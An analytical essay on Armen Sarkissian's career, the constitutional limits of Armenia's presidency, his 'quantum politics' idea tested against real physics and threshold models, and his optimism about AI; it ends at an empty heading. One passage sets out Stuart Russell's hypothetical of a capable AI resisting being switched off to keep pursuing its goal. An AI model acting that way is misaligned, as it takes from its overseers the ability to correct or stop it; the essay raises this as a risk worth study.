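# Armen Sarkissian on artificial intelligence, "quantum politics" and technology outpacing governance

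## His career, and the physics behind the word "quantum"

Armen Sarkissian is an Armenian theoretical physicist, diplomat and businessman who was President of Armenia from April 2018 until early 2022. His idea of "quantum politics" is that connected individuals and sudden movements now drive events, which the parties and parliaments of what he calls "classical" politics can neither foresee nor steer. He also argues that technology, including artificial intelligence, has moved beyond what states can regulate. Both claims rely on his standing as a scientist who has also governed, so it matters what kind of science he did and how much power the Armenian constitution gave him.

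### Four careers

In a 2025 lecture in Los Angeles, transcribed in UCLA's *The 2024-25 Bernard Brodie Distinguished Lecture on the Conditions of Peace*, Sarkissian said that he has had four "lives", in science, diplomacy, business and the presidency. He earned a physics degree at Yerevan State University in 1976 and stayed on to teach.

Much of the detail about these years comes from *Duty and Destiny*, a friendly December 2025 profile that relies on his own account. It was published by the Armenian General Benevolent Union (AGBU), a diaspora charity on whose board he has sat. By that account, he did research on relativity and gravitation, and the KGB questioned him about letters from Nathan Rosen, a physicist in Israel who had worked with Einstein. The Soviet authorities refused six times to let him travel before he could accept an invitation from the astronomer Martin Rees and go to Cambridge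 in 1984, and his family had to stay behind.

Physicists call relativity a classical theory, one in which the present state of things determines a single future. Sarkissian's link to quantum mechanics came through teaching. He told UCLA that he lectured on it in East Germany in the 1980s and that Angela Merkel, then a doctoral student in quantum chemistry, attended. He also founded a unit at Yerevan for the computer modelling of complex systems, a subject arguably closer to the politics he later described than relativity or quantum theory. He and colleagues created Wordtris, a Tetris spin-off in which players build words from falling letters.

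After Armenia became independent in 1991, President Levon Ter-Petrosyan asked him to open an embassy in London. Sarkissian at first thought he could be both a diplomat and a scientist, but soon found that he could not. He went on to hold other ambassadorships in Europe. He became prime minister in November 1996 and resigned the following March after a cancer diagnosis, having served four and a half months, his only time leading a government.

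He then went into business, advising BP, Alcatel, Telefonica and other multinationals from 2001 to 2013, according to the Office of the President of Armenia's *The fourth President of the Republic of Armenia*. He also ran a Eurasia centre at Cambridge's business school and chaired a World Economic Forum council on energy security. The Forum's profile, *Armen Sarkissian*, lists his expertise as geopolitics, market transition, energy, high technology and cybersecurity. He returned to London as ambassador in 2013, and the National Assembly elected him president on 2 March 2018. Since leaving office he has written *The Small States Club* and co-founded ATOM, a health and longevity non-profit.

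### What the president could do

Armenia changed its system of government on the day Sarkissian took office. *Powers of the President of the Republic*, published by the Office of the President of Armenia, records that the country moved from a semi-presidential to a parliamentary system on 9 April 2018, under constitutional amendments of 2015. The president remained head of state, for a single seven-year term, but power over policy went to the government and the prime minister.

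The constitution, whose English text is on the legal database ARLIS, left the president little power. When parliament passed a law, he had 21 days to sign it or ask the Constitutional Court whether it was constitutional. If the court approved the law, he had five days to sign. If he still refused, the speaker of parliament signed in his place. The president could therefore challenge a law as unconstitutional, but he could not block one just because he thought it unwise.

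The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, had noticed this at the drafting stage. Its *First Opinion on the Draft Amendments to the Constitution* (2015) called the president's role in lawmaking "purely formal" and observed that he would be unable to raise political arguments against a bill.

Appointments worked in much the same way. The president appointed ambassadors, ministers and military commanders on the prime minister's recommendation. For most such acts, he had three days to send the proposal back with objections. If the proposer insisted, the president had to sign or go to the Constitutional Court. If he did neither, the act took effect without his signature. The power to declare war belonged to parliament, acting on the government's recommendation, or to the government alone if parliament could not meet. The armed forces answered to the government,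 and in wartime the prime minister was commander-in-chief.

He could still address parliament on matters within his competence, receive foreign envoys, and temporarily fill certain posts if parliament failed to do so for three months. *Armenian president resigns over lack of powers* (2022), from the German broadcaster DW, described the office as "largely symbolic", and the constitutional text supports that description.

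### The resignation

Sarkissian resigned on 23 January 2022, with more than three years of his term left. In *The Statement of the President of the Republic Armen Sarkissian* (Sarkissian, 2022), he complained that the president was supposed to guarantee the state while "having no real tools" to do it. He could not veto bills he thought harmful or influence questions of war and peace. The complaint was pointed, coming little more than a year after Armenia had lost a war with Azerbaijan. He added that political groups had attacked him and his family, and that this had affected his health. He later told AGBU that he had asked himself whether he was having a real impact and concluded that he was not.

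Sarkissian knew the constitution when he accepted the job, but he says in the statement that he did so on the basis of a proposal to give the new presidency tools in foreign policy, investment and relations with the diaspora. The Velvet Revolution of April and May 2018 then brought down the leadership that had put him forward. He says he stayed on to help prevent clashes. He wrote that he wanted checks and balances, not necessarily a return to presidential rule.

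Two investigative outlets suspected another reason. The day after the resignation, *The Pyramid of Lies Collapsed*, by the Armenian outlet Hetq, reported that Sarkissian had held citizenship of St Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state that grants passports to investors. Hetq argued that this was the true cause of his departure. The constitution requires a president to have held only Armenian citizenship for the six years before election, in his case from March 2012. In March 2022, Hetq's partner, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP 2022), dated the citizenship to 2014 at the latest and noted that he had resigned shortly after receiving its questions.

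Sarkissian did not deny having acquired the citizenship. He told OCCRP that he had invested US$500,000 in a luxury hotel some time after 2009 and that a passport came with the investment. He said he had asked for its return in 2013 and had filed renunciation papers, and was "surprised to learn" that a passport might still exist in his name. He told Hetq that he had become a citizen without knowing it, had then asked the company handling the investment to put the citizenship "on hold", and believed that this request had ended it. He said he later gave an instruction to return the passport, discovered in 2017 that the person who should have dealt with it had died, and asked again. Hetq reported that formal renunciation began only shortly before his election.

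A request made in 2013 falls inside the six-year period. His defence therefore depends on the date of the earlier "on hold" letter, which Hetq's report does not give, and on whether such a letter could end a citizenship.

The Office of the President of Armenia rejected the whole story. Its *Statement of the Office of the President of the Republic* (2022) called Hetq's article an attempt to distract the public and referred readers to the resignation statement for the true reasons he resigned. Two days after he stepped down, the country's main security agency received instructions to examine the allegation, according to *Armenian President Faces Fraud Probe After Resignation* by Azatutyun, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Armenian service. The inquiry was still open two years later, when prosecutors spoke to reporters for OCCRP's *U.K. Offshore Ownership Registry Reveals Luxury Properties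 Owned By Armenian Ex-President's Family* (2024).

Both explanations can be true. The sequence of events somewhat supports Hetq's, though it cannot prove a motive. Sarkissian's description of the office is accurate whatever his reason for leaving that week.

### What "quantum" means in physics

Sarkissian explained in the UCLA lecture why he chose the word "quantum". While teaching quantum mechanics, he kept noticing similarities between particles and people. He reasoned that because both are part of the same nature, the laws that govern them "should not be very different". He described his friend Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, as the Isaac Newton of classical diplomacy. Understanding that comparison requires some knowledge of Newton's physics and how quantum physics differs from it.

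If you know the position and velocity of each part of a system, and the forces acting on it, Newton's equation *force = mass × acceleration* gives the system's motion from then on. Ignoring air resistance, a stone dropped from 20 metres always lands after about two seconds, at roughly 20 metres per second. Edmond Halley used Newton's laws to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758. It did, and observing it made no difference to its path.

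Newtonian systems can still be hard to predict. In weather forecasting, small errors in the starting data grow quickly. An error that doubles every two days is about a thousand times larger after twenty days. Physicists call this chaos. Each step follows strictly from the one before, and the forecast fails only because nobody knows the starting point precisely enough, so a surprising outcome is not in itself evidence of quantum behavior.

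Quantum chance is different. Electrons have a property called spin, and a detector that measures spin along a vertical line always gives one of two results, "up" or "down". Before the measurement, the electron can be in a *superposition*, a state that combines both possibilities. Physicists write it as *a*(up) + *b*(down), where the squared sizes of *a* and *b* are the probabilities of the two results.

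An electron in a superposition of up and down is unlike a coin under a cup, which is already heads or tails, and an experiment can show the difference. When electrons are prepared in a certain equal superposition of up and down, a vertical detector gives each result half the time. With the detector turned on its side, the same preparation gives "right" every time. A batch in which half the electrons were already up and half already down would give left and right equally often. The superposition is therefore a definite state in its own right, and hidden ups and downs do not account for it.

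*Measurement* then changes that state. If the vertical detector reads "up", a second vertical measurement straight afterwards will also give "up". But a sideways measurement, which was certain to give "right" before, will now give "left" or "right" at random. Physicists agree on how to calculate these results but still argue about what physically happens during a measurement.

Vertical and sideways spin also illustrate *uncertainty*, because no state fixes both results in advance. Position and momentum (mass times velocity) are another such pair. Under Werner Heisenberg's principle, the spread in one multiplied by the spread in the other is always at least ħ/2, where ħ is a constant of about 10⁻³⁴ in standard units. For an electron confined to the width of an atom, the minimum spread in velocity is hundreds of kilometres per second. For a 70-kilogram person whose position is known to the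 millimetre, it is less than 10⁻³³ metres per second, too small to notice.

Some things remain predictable under quantum mechanics. Nobody can say when a particular atom of carbon-14 will decay, but half of any large sample will have decayed after about 5,700 years. Sarkissian told his audience that a million people "start behaving like a body", and in the same passage he mentioned statistical physics, the theory of large numbers of particles. Physicists built much of that theory in the nineteenth century, before quantum mechanics.

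The last borrowed idea is *entanglement*. Physicists can prepare two electrons together in the state (up, down) − (down, up), divided by √2 so that the probabilities add up to one, then send one to a laboratory in Yerevan and the other to a laboratory in London. If both laboratories measure spin vertically, each gets up or down at random with equal probability, but the two results are always opposite.

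The correlation described so far could also occur with a pair of gloves. If one is posted to each city, whoever opens the left-hand glove knows the other is right-handed. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that quantum mechanics also predicts correlations that such preset properties cannot produce. Suppose each laboratory chooses at random among three directions, 120 degrees apart. If each electron's results for all three directions were fixed in advance, at least two would have to match, since there are only two possible values. The laboratories would then get opposite results at least a third of the time when they chose different directions. Quantum mechanics predicts a quarter. Experiments of this type have agreed with quantum mechanics, and three of the physicists behind them shared the 2022 Nobel Prize.

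Yerevan cannot use this to send London a message. Suppose Yerevan measures at an angle θ to London's vertical detector. Half the time Yerevan gets "up", and London then gets "up" with probability sin²(θ/2). The other half of the time Yerevan gets "down", and London gets "up" with probability cos²(θ/2). Nobody in Yerevan can choose which result comes out. The two squares add up to one, so London's overall chance of "up" is exactly one half, whatever angle Yerevan picks and even if Yerevan measures nothing. London sees only a random list, and the pattern appears when the two laboratories compare results, by telephone for example.

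## "Quantum politics": the idea and its first test, 2018 to 2020

Sarkissian was talking publicly about quantum politics within months of becoming president. In *We are at a turning point in our history* (President of Armenia, 2021), a speech at the University of Bologna, he said he had begun using the phrase in the early 2000s, at the World Economic Forum and elsewhere.

That may be so, since much of what people say at Davos goes unrecorded, but no published record from those years seems to confirm it. The World Economic Forum's profiles of him from before his presidency do not mention quantum politics. Others at Davos were worrying about the same problem. The technology site IT Pro, in *World Economic Forum*, described a session with Vaira Vike-Freiberga, president of Latvia until 2007, where panellists argued that a more connected world made terrorism and other global risks harder to manage.

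The record is clear from September 2018, when Sarkissian explained quantum politics to the *Financial Times*. Writers soon credited him with inventing the term. The Indian magazine The Week did so in *Era of quantum politics* (2018). Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, and Thierry Malleret did the same in their 2020 book on the pandemic, as Kocharyan reported in *Armenian president's brainchild theory addressed in "first policy book"*. Malleret already had a connection to Sarkissian. He ran the journal that had hosted Sarkissian's talk on "quantum leadership" in April 2020, according to *President Armen Sarkissian participated at the webinar* (President of Armenia, 2020).

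The American political scientist Theodore Becker had already edited a book called *Quantum Politics* in 1991. Del Rosso (2022) also recalls, in *Making the Case for Quantum International Relations*, that the former US secretary of state George Shultz spoke of "quantum diplomacy" in the 1990s. In 2015 the political scientist Alexander Wendt published *Quantum Mind and Social Science*, which proposes that human consciousness is itself a quantum process. By then scholars had begun meeting in Sydney for the Q Symposium, on quantum ideas in world politics. The World Economic Forum's article about the second meeting, *When quantum mechanics and international relations collide*, has a section headed "Quantum politics" but does not mention Sarkissian. After the 2016 US election, Quartz's *Want to understand how Trump happened?* advised readers to look beyond Newton.

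So Sarkissian did not coin the phrase "quantum politics", though he may well have come up with it independently. He added the experience of a head of state who had watched a revolution while in office.

### What he means by it

Sarkissian gave his clearest explanation to a journalist over lunch in Yerevan, published in the Financial Times as *'The moment you stop learning, you die'* (2019). "By the quantum, I mean the individual particle," he said. In classical politics, he argued, organised connection through nations, religions, ideologies and parties is what counts, and change is slow and fairly predictable. In quantum politics, anyone with an internet connection can have an effect by voicing an opinion, and events move quickly and seemingly at random.

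The two kinds of politics overlap. In February 2020 Sarkissian told an audience at the Munich Security Conference that the world was "half-classical and half-quantum", according to *President Armen Sarkissian spoke as a keynote speaker at the discussions* (President of Armenia, 2020). Classical democracy takes place at elections, which give a government four or five years in office, while the newer kind goes on online every hour.

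*Armen Sarkissian the keynote speaker at the Abu Dhabi world forum* (President of Armenia, 2019) includes his standard examples: Emmanuel Macron's election, Brexit, Donald Trump and Armenia's revolution. They are less clear-cut than he suggests. Macron founded a party and won a conventional two-round election. Trump took over one of the two oldest parties in America, and the British government called the Brexit referendum. In each case a movement or an outsider surprised the establishment, but then needed an old institution to gain power. Sarkissian also told the *Financial Times* that Macron had become a victim of quantum politics when the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests) organised online against him. They forced concessions, but he stayed in office and won again in 2022.

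### Testing the analogies

The particle comparison is meant to explain how one person can have a huge effect. In Munich, Sarkissian described the Armenian revolution as a chain reaction among "particles charged with great energy". In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons. Whether the reaction grows depends on how many of these neutrons, on average, split another nucleus. If the number is 2, a single fission leads to 1,024 in the tenth generation. If it is 0.9, the tenth generation averages about a third of a fission and the reaction dies out.

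Quantum mechanics explains why the nucleus splits, but the multiplication in a chain reaction is ordinary arithmetic. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for infections, and it would work equally well for a Facebook post that each reader forwards to two friends. Electrons are also an odd analogy for individuals, since all electrons are identical. Some of the connected people Sarkissian points to were hardly typical. Trump had 54.7 million Twitter followers in 2018, and Kim Kardashian, whom Sarkissian counted as an asset to Armenia, had 141 million on Instagram.

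His second comparison concerns observers. In *President Armen Sarkissian*, an interview with the British business magazine CFI.co, he said that the quantum world changes with the observer's vantage point. He added that Facebook and Google give each user a different version of events, and "thus, the act of observing changes reality".

A quantum measurement changes the thing measured, but two physicists who read the same detector get the same answer. Two Armenians with different news feeds get different reports of the same demonstration, and neither report changes how many people attended. News can change what readers do next. If enough people read that a bank is failing and withdraw their money, the bank will fail. This feedback is important, but every step in it is classical, and bank runs were happening long before quantum mechanics was developed.

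Sarkissian's best political examples involve connection at a distance, although this is where his physics is weakest. *The Financial Times discusses the essence of "quantum politics" with Armenia's president*, an article on the Armenian news site Panorama.am, reports his view that Armenians in California, who can follow and react to events at home, show "a new quantum quality". In Munich he described how this affects a government. Thousands of comments on tax policy arrive through Facebook, most of them from fake accounts, and some of the rest come from people in Pasadena who will never pay the tax. A minister then has to work out who the constituents are.

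That is a real difficulty, but it has nothing to do with entanglement, which cannot carry messages as Facebook does. Telegraph signals were already crossing the Atlantic in minutes in 1866, so the speed is not new either. Sending messages has since become cheaper, and more people can do it.

Sarkissian also suggested to the *Financial Times* that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle could describe social events. To apply it to politics, someone would have to name two political quantities to stand in for position and momentum, explain why measuring one more precisely must make the other less certain, and find the constant that sets the limit. Without that, "uncertainty" is meant only in the ordinary sense that nobody knows what will happen.

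He wants the analogy to help with forecasting too. In *We need an era of quantum politics* (Sarkissian, 2020), an essay for the *Financial Times*, he wrote that thinking of the world as quantum would let people predict events "with some degree of probability". Insurers were already doing that in the eighteenth century. To show that a quantum outlook does it better, he would have to publish probabilities in advance and check them against what happens, and his speeches from these years contain no such forecasts.

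The *Financial Times* put the idea to Jim Al-Khalili, a physicist at the University of Surrey, who doubted the parallels but agreed that the world was becoming too complex to manage easily. In the 2020 essay, Sarkissian mentions that his bedtime reading is a book Al-Khalili co-wrote on quantum effects in living things.

### Quantum risk and the pandemic

In January 2019 Sarkissian told a seminar at Armenia's National Academy of Sciences that he had worked for years on a theory of "the quantum nature of global risks", by which he meant epidemics, terrorism and financial crises. *President Armen Sarkissian made a statement at the scientific seminar* (President of Armenia, 2019) records him saying that two centuries ago an epidemic starting in China would have taken years to reach Europe, but that now the second outbreak might be in Argentina or New York. He called such risks quantum "first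 and foremost because of the speed".

The example came true a year later. He deserves some credit for choosing it, though he gave no date or probability, and public health experts had been issuing similar warnings since the SARS outbreak of 2003. The explanation is wrong as physics because speed is not a mark of quantum behaviour. Light is also fast in classical theory, and a carbon-14 atom may take thousands of years to decay, although its decay is a quantum process.

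He had a second reason for the word. At a reception in Abu Dhabi that same month, according to the President of Armenia's transcript, he said that a classical particle must cover the distance from A to B, while a quantum particle could be anywhere. A virus does cover the distance, but because it travels by aeroplane, it can seem to jump to New York without passing through the countries in between. In 2013 the physicists Dirk Brockmann and Dirk Helbing redrew the world map so that places with heavy air traffic between them lay close together. SARS in 2003 and swine flu in 2009 had seemed to jump at random on a geographic map, but on the new one they spread outwards in fairly regular waves, and distance from the source gave a good estimate of when each country would see its first case.

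This arguably supports Sarkissian's practical point. He told the academy that analysts should borrow methods from physics, chemistry and biology, as Armenpress reported in *'Artificial Intelligence will be crucial'*. Brockmann and Helbing did roughly that, without needing quantum theory.

The pandemic also tested whether the idea could guide a government's decisions. In Munich, Sarkissian dismissed border closures and bans on Chinese travellers as a "classical solution". By his own account, though, the presidential palace had introduced strict rules that same month. Staff sat one to an office and talked by Skype, and he asked the Chinese ambassador to keep his distance. These were sensible, entirely classical precautions. In his 2020 essay for the *Financial Times*, he wrote that the virus had hit Armenia harder, relative to its population, than many other countries.

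### The Velvet Revolution

Sarkissian's main evidence is Armenia's 2018 revolution. Serzh Sargsyan, president for ten years, had moved to the newly powerful post of prime minister, and protests forced him out within days. Sarkissian told CFI.co that nobody needed an organisation to close a street in Yerevan. Someone with a smartphone put out the word on Facebook, and strangers came and closed it. The protests had no hierarchy passing down orders, but they did not become chaotic.

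Sarkissian has described the revolution in more than one way. At a reception in Abu Dhabi on 15 January 2019, he said it began with five people, grew to hundreds of thousands in two weeks, and "was not organized". The next day, also in Abu Dhabi, he described a demonstration "led by a young journalist".

The journalist was Nikol Pashinyan, a member of parliament since 2012 who had helped lead an opposition alliance called Yelk ("Way Out"). CFI.co printed Sarkissian's remarks about the absence of hierarchy alongside its own account, which puts Pashinyan at the centre throughout. He set out almost alone from Gyumri, the second city, and walked for two weeks. Thousands had joined him by the time he reached Yerevan on 13 April. He called for civil disobedience and led the crowds that occupied squares and blocked traffic. The authorities and Sarkissian evidently saw him as central too. The authorities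 arrested him to stop the protests, and Sarkissian walked into Republic Square, against his advisers' wishes, to talk to him and calm things down.

Still, Sarkissian is partly right. Pashinyan's arrest enraged people and did not end the protests, which would probably have faltered if they had depended on orders from the top. The authorities released him the next day, and Sargsyan resigned a few hours later. The fairest description is that Pashinyan set the demand and the timing and was the movement's public face, while thousands of people who had never met him decided for themselves which streets to block. Parliament rejected Pashinyan as prime minister on 1 May, then elected him on 8 May under pressure from the protests.

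### A crowd without quantum theory

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, published by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978, offers an explanation of how a handful of marchers could become a crowd of 200,000 without a "quantum" process. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will.

In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2 to join. This continues until all 100 are protesting.

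If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first protester still starts, but nobody will join a crowd of one. The two people with threshold 2 are waiting for a second protester, and everyone else is waiting for them, so the protest ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference that no opinion poll could detect.

The result also holds when the thresholds are less neatly spaced. If they follow a bell curve with an average of 25, raising the standard deviation from 12 to 13 increases the number of people who end up protesting from about four in 100 to nearly all of them.

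Nothing in the model is random, so anyone with the full list of thresholds could work out the result beforehand. The outcome is a surprise because nobody has the list, and people may not know their own threshold until they face the choice. The economist Timur Kuran used this reasoning in 1991 to explain why the fall of communism in Eastern Europe astonished even those who brought it about. Sarkissian told CFI.co a similar story, from before smartphones, about how he failed as a Soviet professor to imagine that the Soviet Union could collapse.

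Social media fit easily into the model. A live video of a blocked street shows viewers at home how many people have already joined, so thresholds that would have gone unmet in 1988 can be met in an afternoon. Nobody measured thresholds in Yerevan, so the model cannot prove that the revolution grew this way. But it does show that a revolution can be sudden and unforeseen without being "quantum".

It also explains the protests that fade, which Sarkissian's examples leave out. In 2015 young Armenians used Facebook to organise large protests in Yerevan against a rise in electricity prices. They won a concession on the price, but Sargsyan stayed in power until 2018, although the country and the technology were much the same in both years.

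### Metaphor or literal claim

Sarkissian's reply to most of this is that he never meant to apply the equations. He told CFI.co in 2019 that he was not saying he could "directly apply the theory of quantum mechanics to human society". He said he was offering "a method of thinking and logic", or a mathematical method for predicting what a society might do.

If quantum politics is a way of thinking, the objections from physics matter much less. A metaphor can be useful without being accurate, and this one may well prompt an official who still believes that controlling the parties means controlling the country to reconsider. But then it can't claim authority from physics either, and it has to compete with threshold models and network maps, which predict more precisely when a crowd will form or where a disease will spread next.

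By mentioning mathematics, Sarkissian commits himself to more. Some psychologists use the mathematics of quantum theory without supposing that brains are quantum devices. Answers to a survey can depend on the order of the questions, much as the results of vertical and sideways spin measurements depend on which comes first. The psychologists' model predicts that the share of people who answer yes to one question and no to the other should be the same in either order. Zheng Wang, Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues tested this prediction in 2014 on 70 national surveys in the United States, and it held up well. Sarkissian has not published anything comparable. In January 2019 he said that his book on global risks would be out that spring. By August 2020 he was writing *A Quantum World* with his son Hayk, an investor, and he read aloud from its preface in Bologna in October 2021.

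At other times he goes much further. In Munich he introduced quantum politics as a term with a "figurative meaning", but later in the same lecture he pointed out that quantum mechanics explains atoms and molecules as well as single particles. He asked why it should not explain human society too, and answered, "I believe, it can." Taken literally, this puts him close to Wendt, and it requires quantum effects to last long enough in warm, wet brains to influence a decision. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in neurons would vanish in less than a trillionth of a second, while neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. People are part of nature, as Sarkissian says, but that doesn't mean explaining their behaviour requires quantum mechanics, just as engineers can design bridges using Newtonian mechanics.

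In his Bologna speech, Sarkissian asked his audience to take the word "quantum" "both as a metaphor and as an actual change" in people's lives. The actual change he described is that new technologies and communications increasingly rest on quantum mechanics. That is true of the transistors and lasers behind the internet, but relying on these devices does not make a society behave like a quantum system.

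"Actual change" is better read as a claim that connected politics produces more upheavals than the old kind did. The *Financial Times* asked him whether the Russian Revolution of October 1917 had not been much the same. He conceded that it had, but said that such events used to come once every 80 years and could now come every year. Eighty years is far too long, given the revolutions of 1848, 1905, 1917, 1979 and 1989, but the trend he describes does have support. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who counts mass campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, found in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that more nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s than in any other decade since 1900. Their success rate, however, fell from about two-thirds in the 1990s to roughly one-third in the 2010s. Chenoweth thinks one reason is that movements had come to rely on digital organising,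 which gathers crowds quickly but leaves little organisation for negotiating or planning.

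## AI and institutions that fall behind: his claim from 2019 to 2021 and the record since

Sarkissian argued that the technology that lets crowds move faster than political parties also leaves governments behind, a claim he made most sharply in 2021. He was not at all worried about AI, which most people now have in mind when they worry about technology escaping control. Throughout his presidency, he told audiences to welcome AI.

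### An optimist about AI

In January 2019, Sarkissian introduced his theory of quantum risk in a talk at the National Academy of Sciences, where he also said that AI would be "crucial" in this century. He meant machine learning. Armenpress reported that he described servers spread over several hectares, backed by billions of dollars of investment and running mathematics that lets the system educate itself. He compared the century to a moving train and said Armenia's strength in mathematics and physics could earn it a seat.

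He disliked the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution", Klaus Schwab's name for the merging of digital, biological and physical technology, because he expected the revolutions to come too fast to number. He preferred "rapid evolution". He also compared the connected world to a body full of nerve fibres and said that adding a little AI might make it a conscious being, which he called an artistic description.

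Schwab nevertheless invited him to Davos the following January to lead discussion of the "quantum-related agenda". The letter, which Armenpress quoted, welcomed him "once again", so he had evidently been there before. On 21 January 2020 he shared a panel on inequality with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. According to *President Armen Sarkissian as a keynote speaker participated* (President of Armenia, 2020), he predicted that in five, ten or twenty years two robots would assemble a customer's car while the customer was out buying food. He expected cheap labour to matter less and know-how more. He also said small countries would benefit because, technologically, "we all start from the same point", which is hard to reconcile with the hectares of servers he had described a year earlier.

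On the same panel he said that there were "no regulations" in this new world, and he wondered whether anyone could regulate a market in ideas. But he also said, "We are entering a new world, and I am not afraid of that fact."

Sarkissian's visit to Switzerland was partly a sales trip. *Working visit of the President Armen Sarkissian to the Swiss Confederation* (President of Armenia, 2020) lists meetings with Thales, Microsoft, Siemens, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Apple's Tim Cook. At most of them he promoted ATOM, his plan to bring AI research to Armenia. Over lunch with Swiss and Armenian business people, he admitted that politicians and investors could no longer predict much, but added that uncertainty breeds opportunities. He had almost no power over policy and his most useful work was attracting investors, so he had good reason to sound confident. His confidence may have been sincere,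 but the need to attract investors may explain why he said so little about the risks.

His fullest statement on AI grew out of a speech he gave that same month to a forum on women in sustainability in Abu Dhabi. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, published it as an essay in March 2020, and his office reposted it in April. In *AI and humans will co-exist, not compete, and AI will serve us*, Sarkissian described himself as a scientist who had worked on early models of AI and said he saw "no tangible reason" to fear it. In *Artificial intelligence will benefit women, says Armenian President* (2020), Masdar, an Abu Dhabi energy company that had pledged to build solar plants in Armenia, quoted him more strongly as saying that humanity had "nothing to fear".

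The essay's main argument is about jobs. Mechanisation, electricity and computers each frightened people at first but eventually created far more jobs than they displaced. Sarkissian expected the same of AI, provided that workers learned new skills and countries stopped wasting women's talents.

Three cases are not many. A rising total of jobs would also have been little comfort to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s and whom Sarkissian cites as an example of needless fear. A weaver could work a whole lifetime without seeing much of the benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen has pointed out that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%.

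The pattern could also break. Earlier machines took over some tasks, but people remained better than machines at the rest, including the new tasks that the machines created. If AI can learn the new tasks as well, the history of steam and electricity is a poor guide. Sarkissian had told the academy that AI educates itself, but did not consider how this might affect the comparison.

### Who decides

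Sarkissian came closest to discussing misuse in June 2020, at CogX, an online AI conference. He again said that people should not fear AI, which he ranked with electricity and computers. But *President Armen Sarkissian participated at the prestigious CogX2020 conference* (President of Armenia, 2020) records that he warned that new leaders without morals would cause "huge problems" and wanted schools to teach morality. He said he praised the quantum world but was "very classical" about values. Better-educated leaders would help, but they would not stop a criminal with a capable model or a well-meaning company that releases a product before testing it properly.

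In December 2021, at the Ada Lovelace Festival, a German technology event, Sarkissian said he expected people to stay in control of politics, making the decisions with AI's help. He compared politics to chess, which every Armenian child learns at school. Nobody can become world champion today without training on a computer, he said in *We must understand that we are entering a completely different era* (President of Armenia, 2021), but the players are still people because chess is also a struggle between characters.

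Chess supports Sarkissian's prediction that "people will make decisions" less well than it seems to. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterwards, a good player working with a program could beat the program alone, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little. People still choose the moves at tournaments because the rules ban computer help during play, and organisers search players for hidden devices to enforce the ban. The ban exists because spectators want to watch two people compete. A government or an army that let software decide might gain an advantage over its rivals, with no organiser to enforce a ban. Keeping decisions with people would therefore require somebody to write and enforce a rule.

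Sarkissian does not consider in any of these texts whether people could lose control of AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had explained the worry in *Human Compatible*, published a few months before the essay in The National. If engineers give a very capable machine a goal that differs slightly from what they want, the machine has a reason to stop them from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. This requires neither malice nor consciousness. Sceptics reply that engineers would notice and correct such behaviour while the systems were still weak. Sarkissian might well have agreed with the sceptics, but in saying "AI will serve us" he assumed their answer without stating it. He was well placed to hear the argument, since Martin Rees, who had invited him to Cambridge in the 1980s, co-founded a centre there in 2012 to study extreme risks from technology, including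 AI.

### The Bologna argument

Sarkissian's alarm about institutions is clearest in his Bologna speech of October 2021. Technology, he said, was developing "far beyond any regulation or any state oversight". The transcript from the President of Armenia does not mention AI. His examples are the internet and smart devices. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. New technologies and communication systems increasingly rest on quantum mechanics.
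2. They have connected people so closely that a small local event can have very large effects elsewhere.
3. Social, political and economic life has therefore come under the influence of "the properties of quantum mechanics".
4. People still organise their institutions and beliefs on "classical (Newtonian)" lines.
5. This mismatch lies behind the sense of jumping from one crisis to the next, and it could derail two centuries of progress.

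Step 3 needs the most support. It does not follow from the first two, since using quantum devices does not make people quantum. Sarkissian could drop it and lose very little, because he would still have a good argument that does not depend on physics. Connected technology makes events move faster, but institutions still move at their old speed, so they respond too late.

The argument then depends more on step 4. Presumably a Newtonian institution is one whose designers thought they could foresee what it would face. Some laws fit that description, such as those that list the technologies they cover. But people invented deposit insurance, courts of appeal and regular elections because they expected surprises. Much official slowness is also deliberate. Armenia's president had 21 days to examine a law so that somebody could catch a mistake.

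"Any regulation" was also too strong when he said it. Less than three months earlier, Amazon had disclosed that Luxembourg's data protection authority had fined it €746 million under European privacy law.

Sarkissian was hopeful and anxious about AI at the same time, rather than simply becoming more anxious between 2020 and 2021. Within days of telling Abu Dhabi not to fear AI, he told Davos that there were no regulations, and he gave the cheerful talk about chess two months after Bologna. The two views are compatible if AI is harmless in itself and the only danger is that slow institutions will miss its benefits. This seems to be roughly what he thought, since he urges schools and universities in the essay in The National to adapt "first to stay competitive".

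Still, the two views are hard to reconcile. AI will go on serving people only if someone can inspect it, limit it and punish those who abuse it, and much of that work falls to governments. If technology really is beyond their oversight, Sarkissian's best reason for being calm about AI no longer holds.

A full account of the theory might have dealt with this. He told the Davos panel that he had presented the theory in a 600-page book that would be out soon, and the essay in The National described *Quantum Behaviour of Global Risks* as "soon-to-be-released". *A Quantum World*, which he told his Bologna audience he had "just finished", may be the same work under another title. Neither seems to have been published. A later speaker biography, HowTheLightGetsIn's *We need quantum politics to tackle today's challenges*, lists *The Small States Club* as his most recent book. Readers can examine the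 theory only in the speeches, the essays and the preface he read in Bologna.

### The pacing problem

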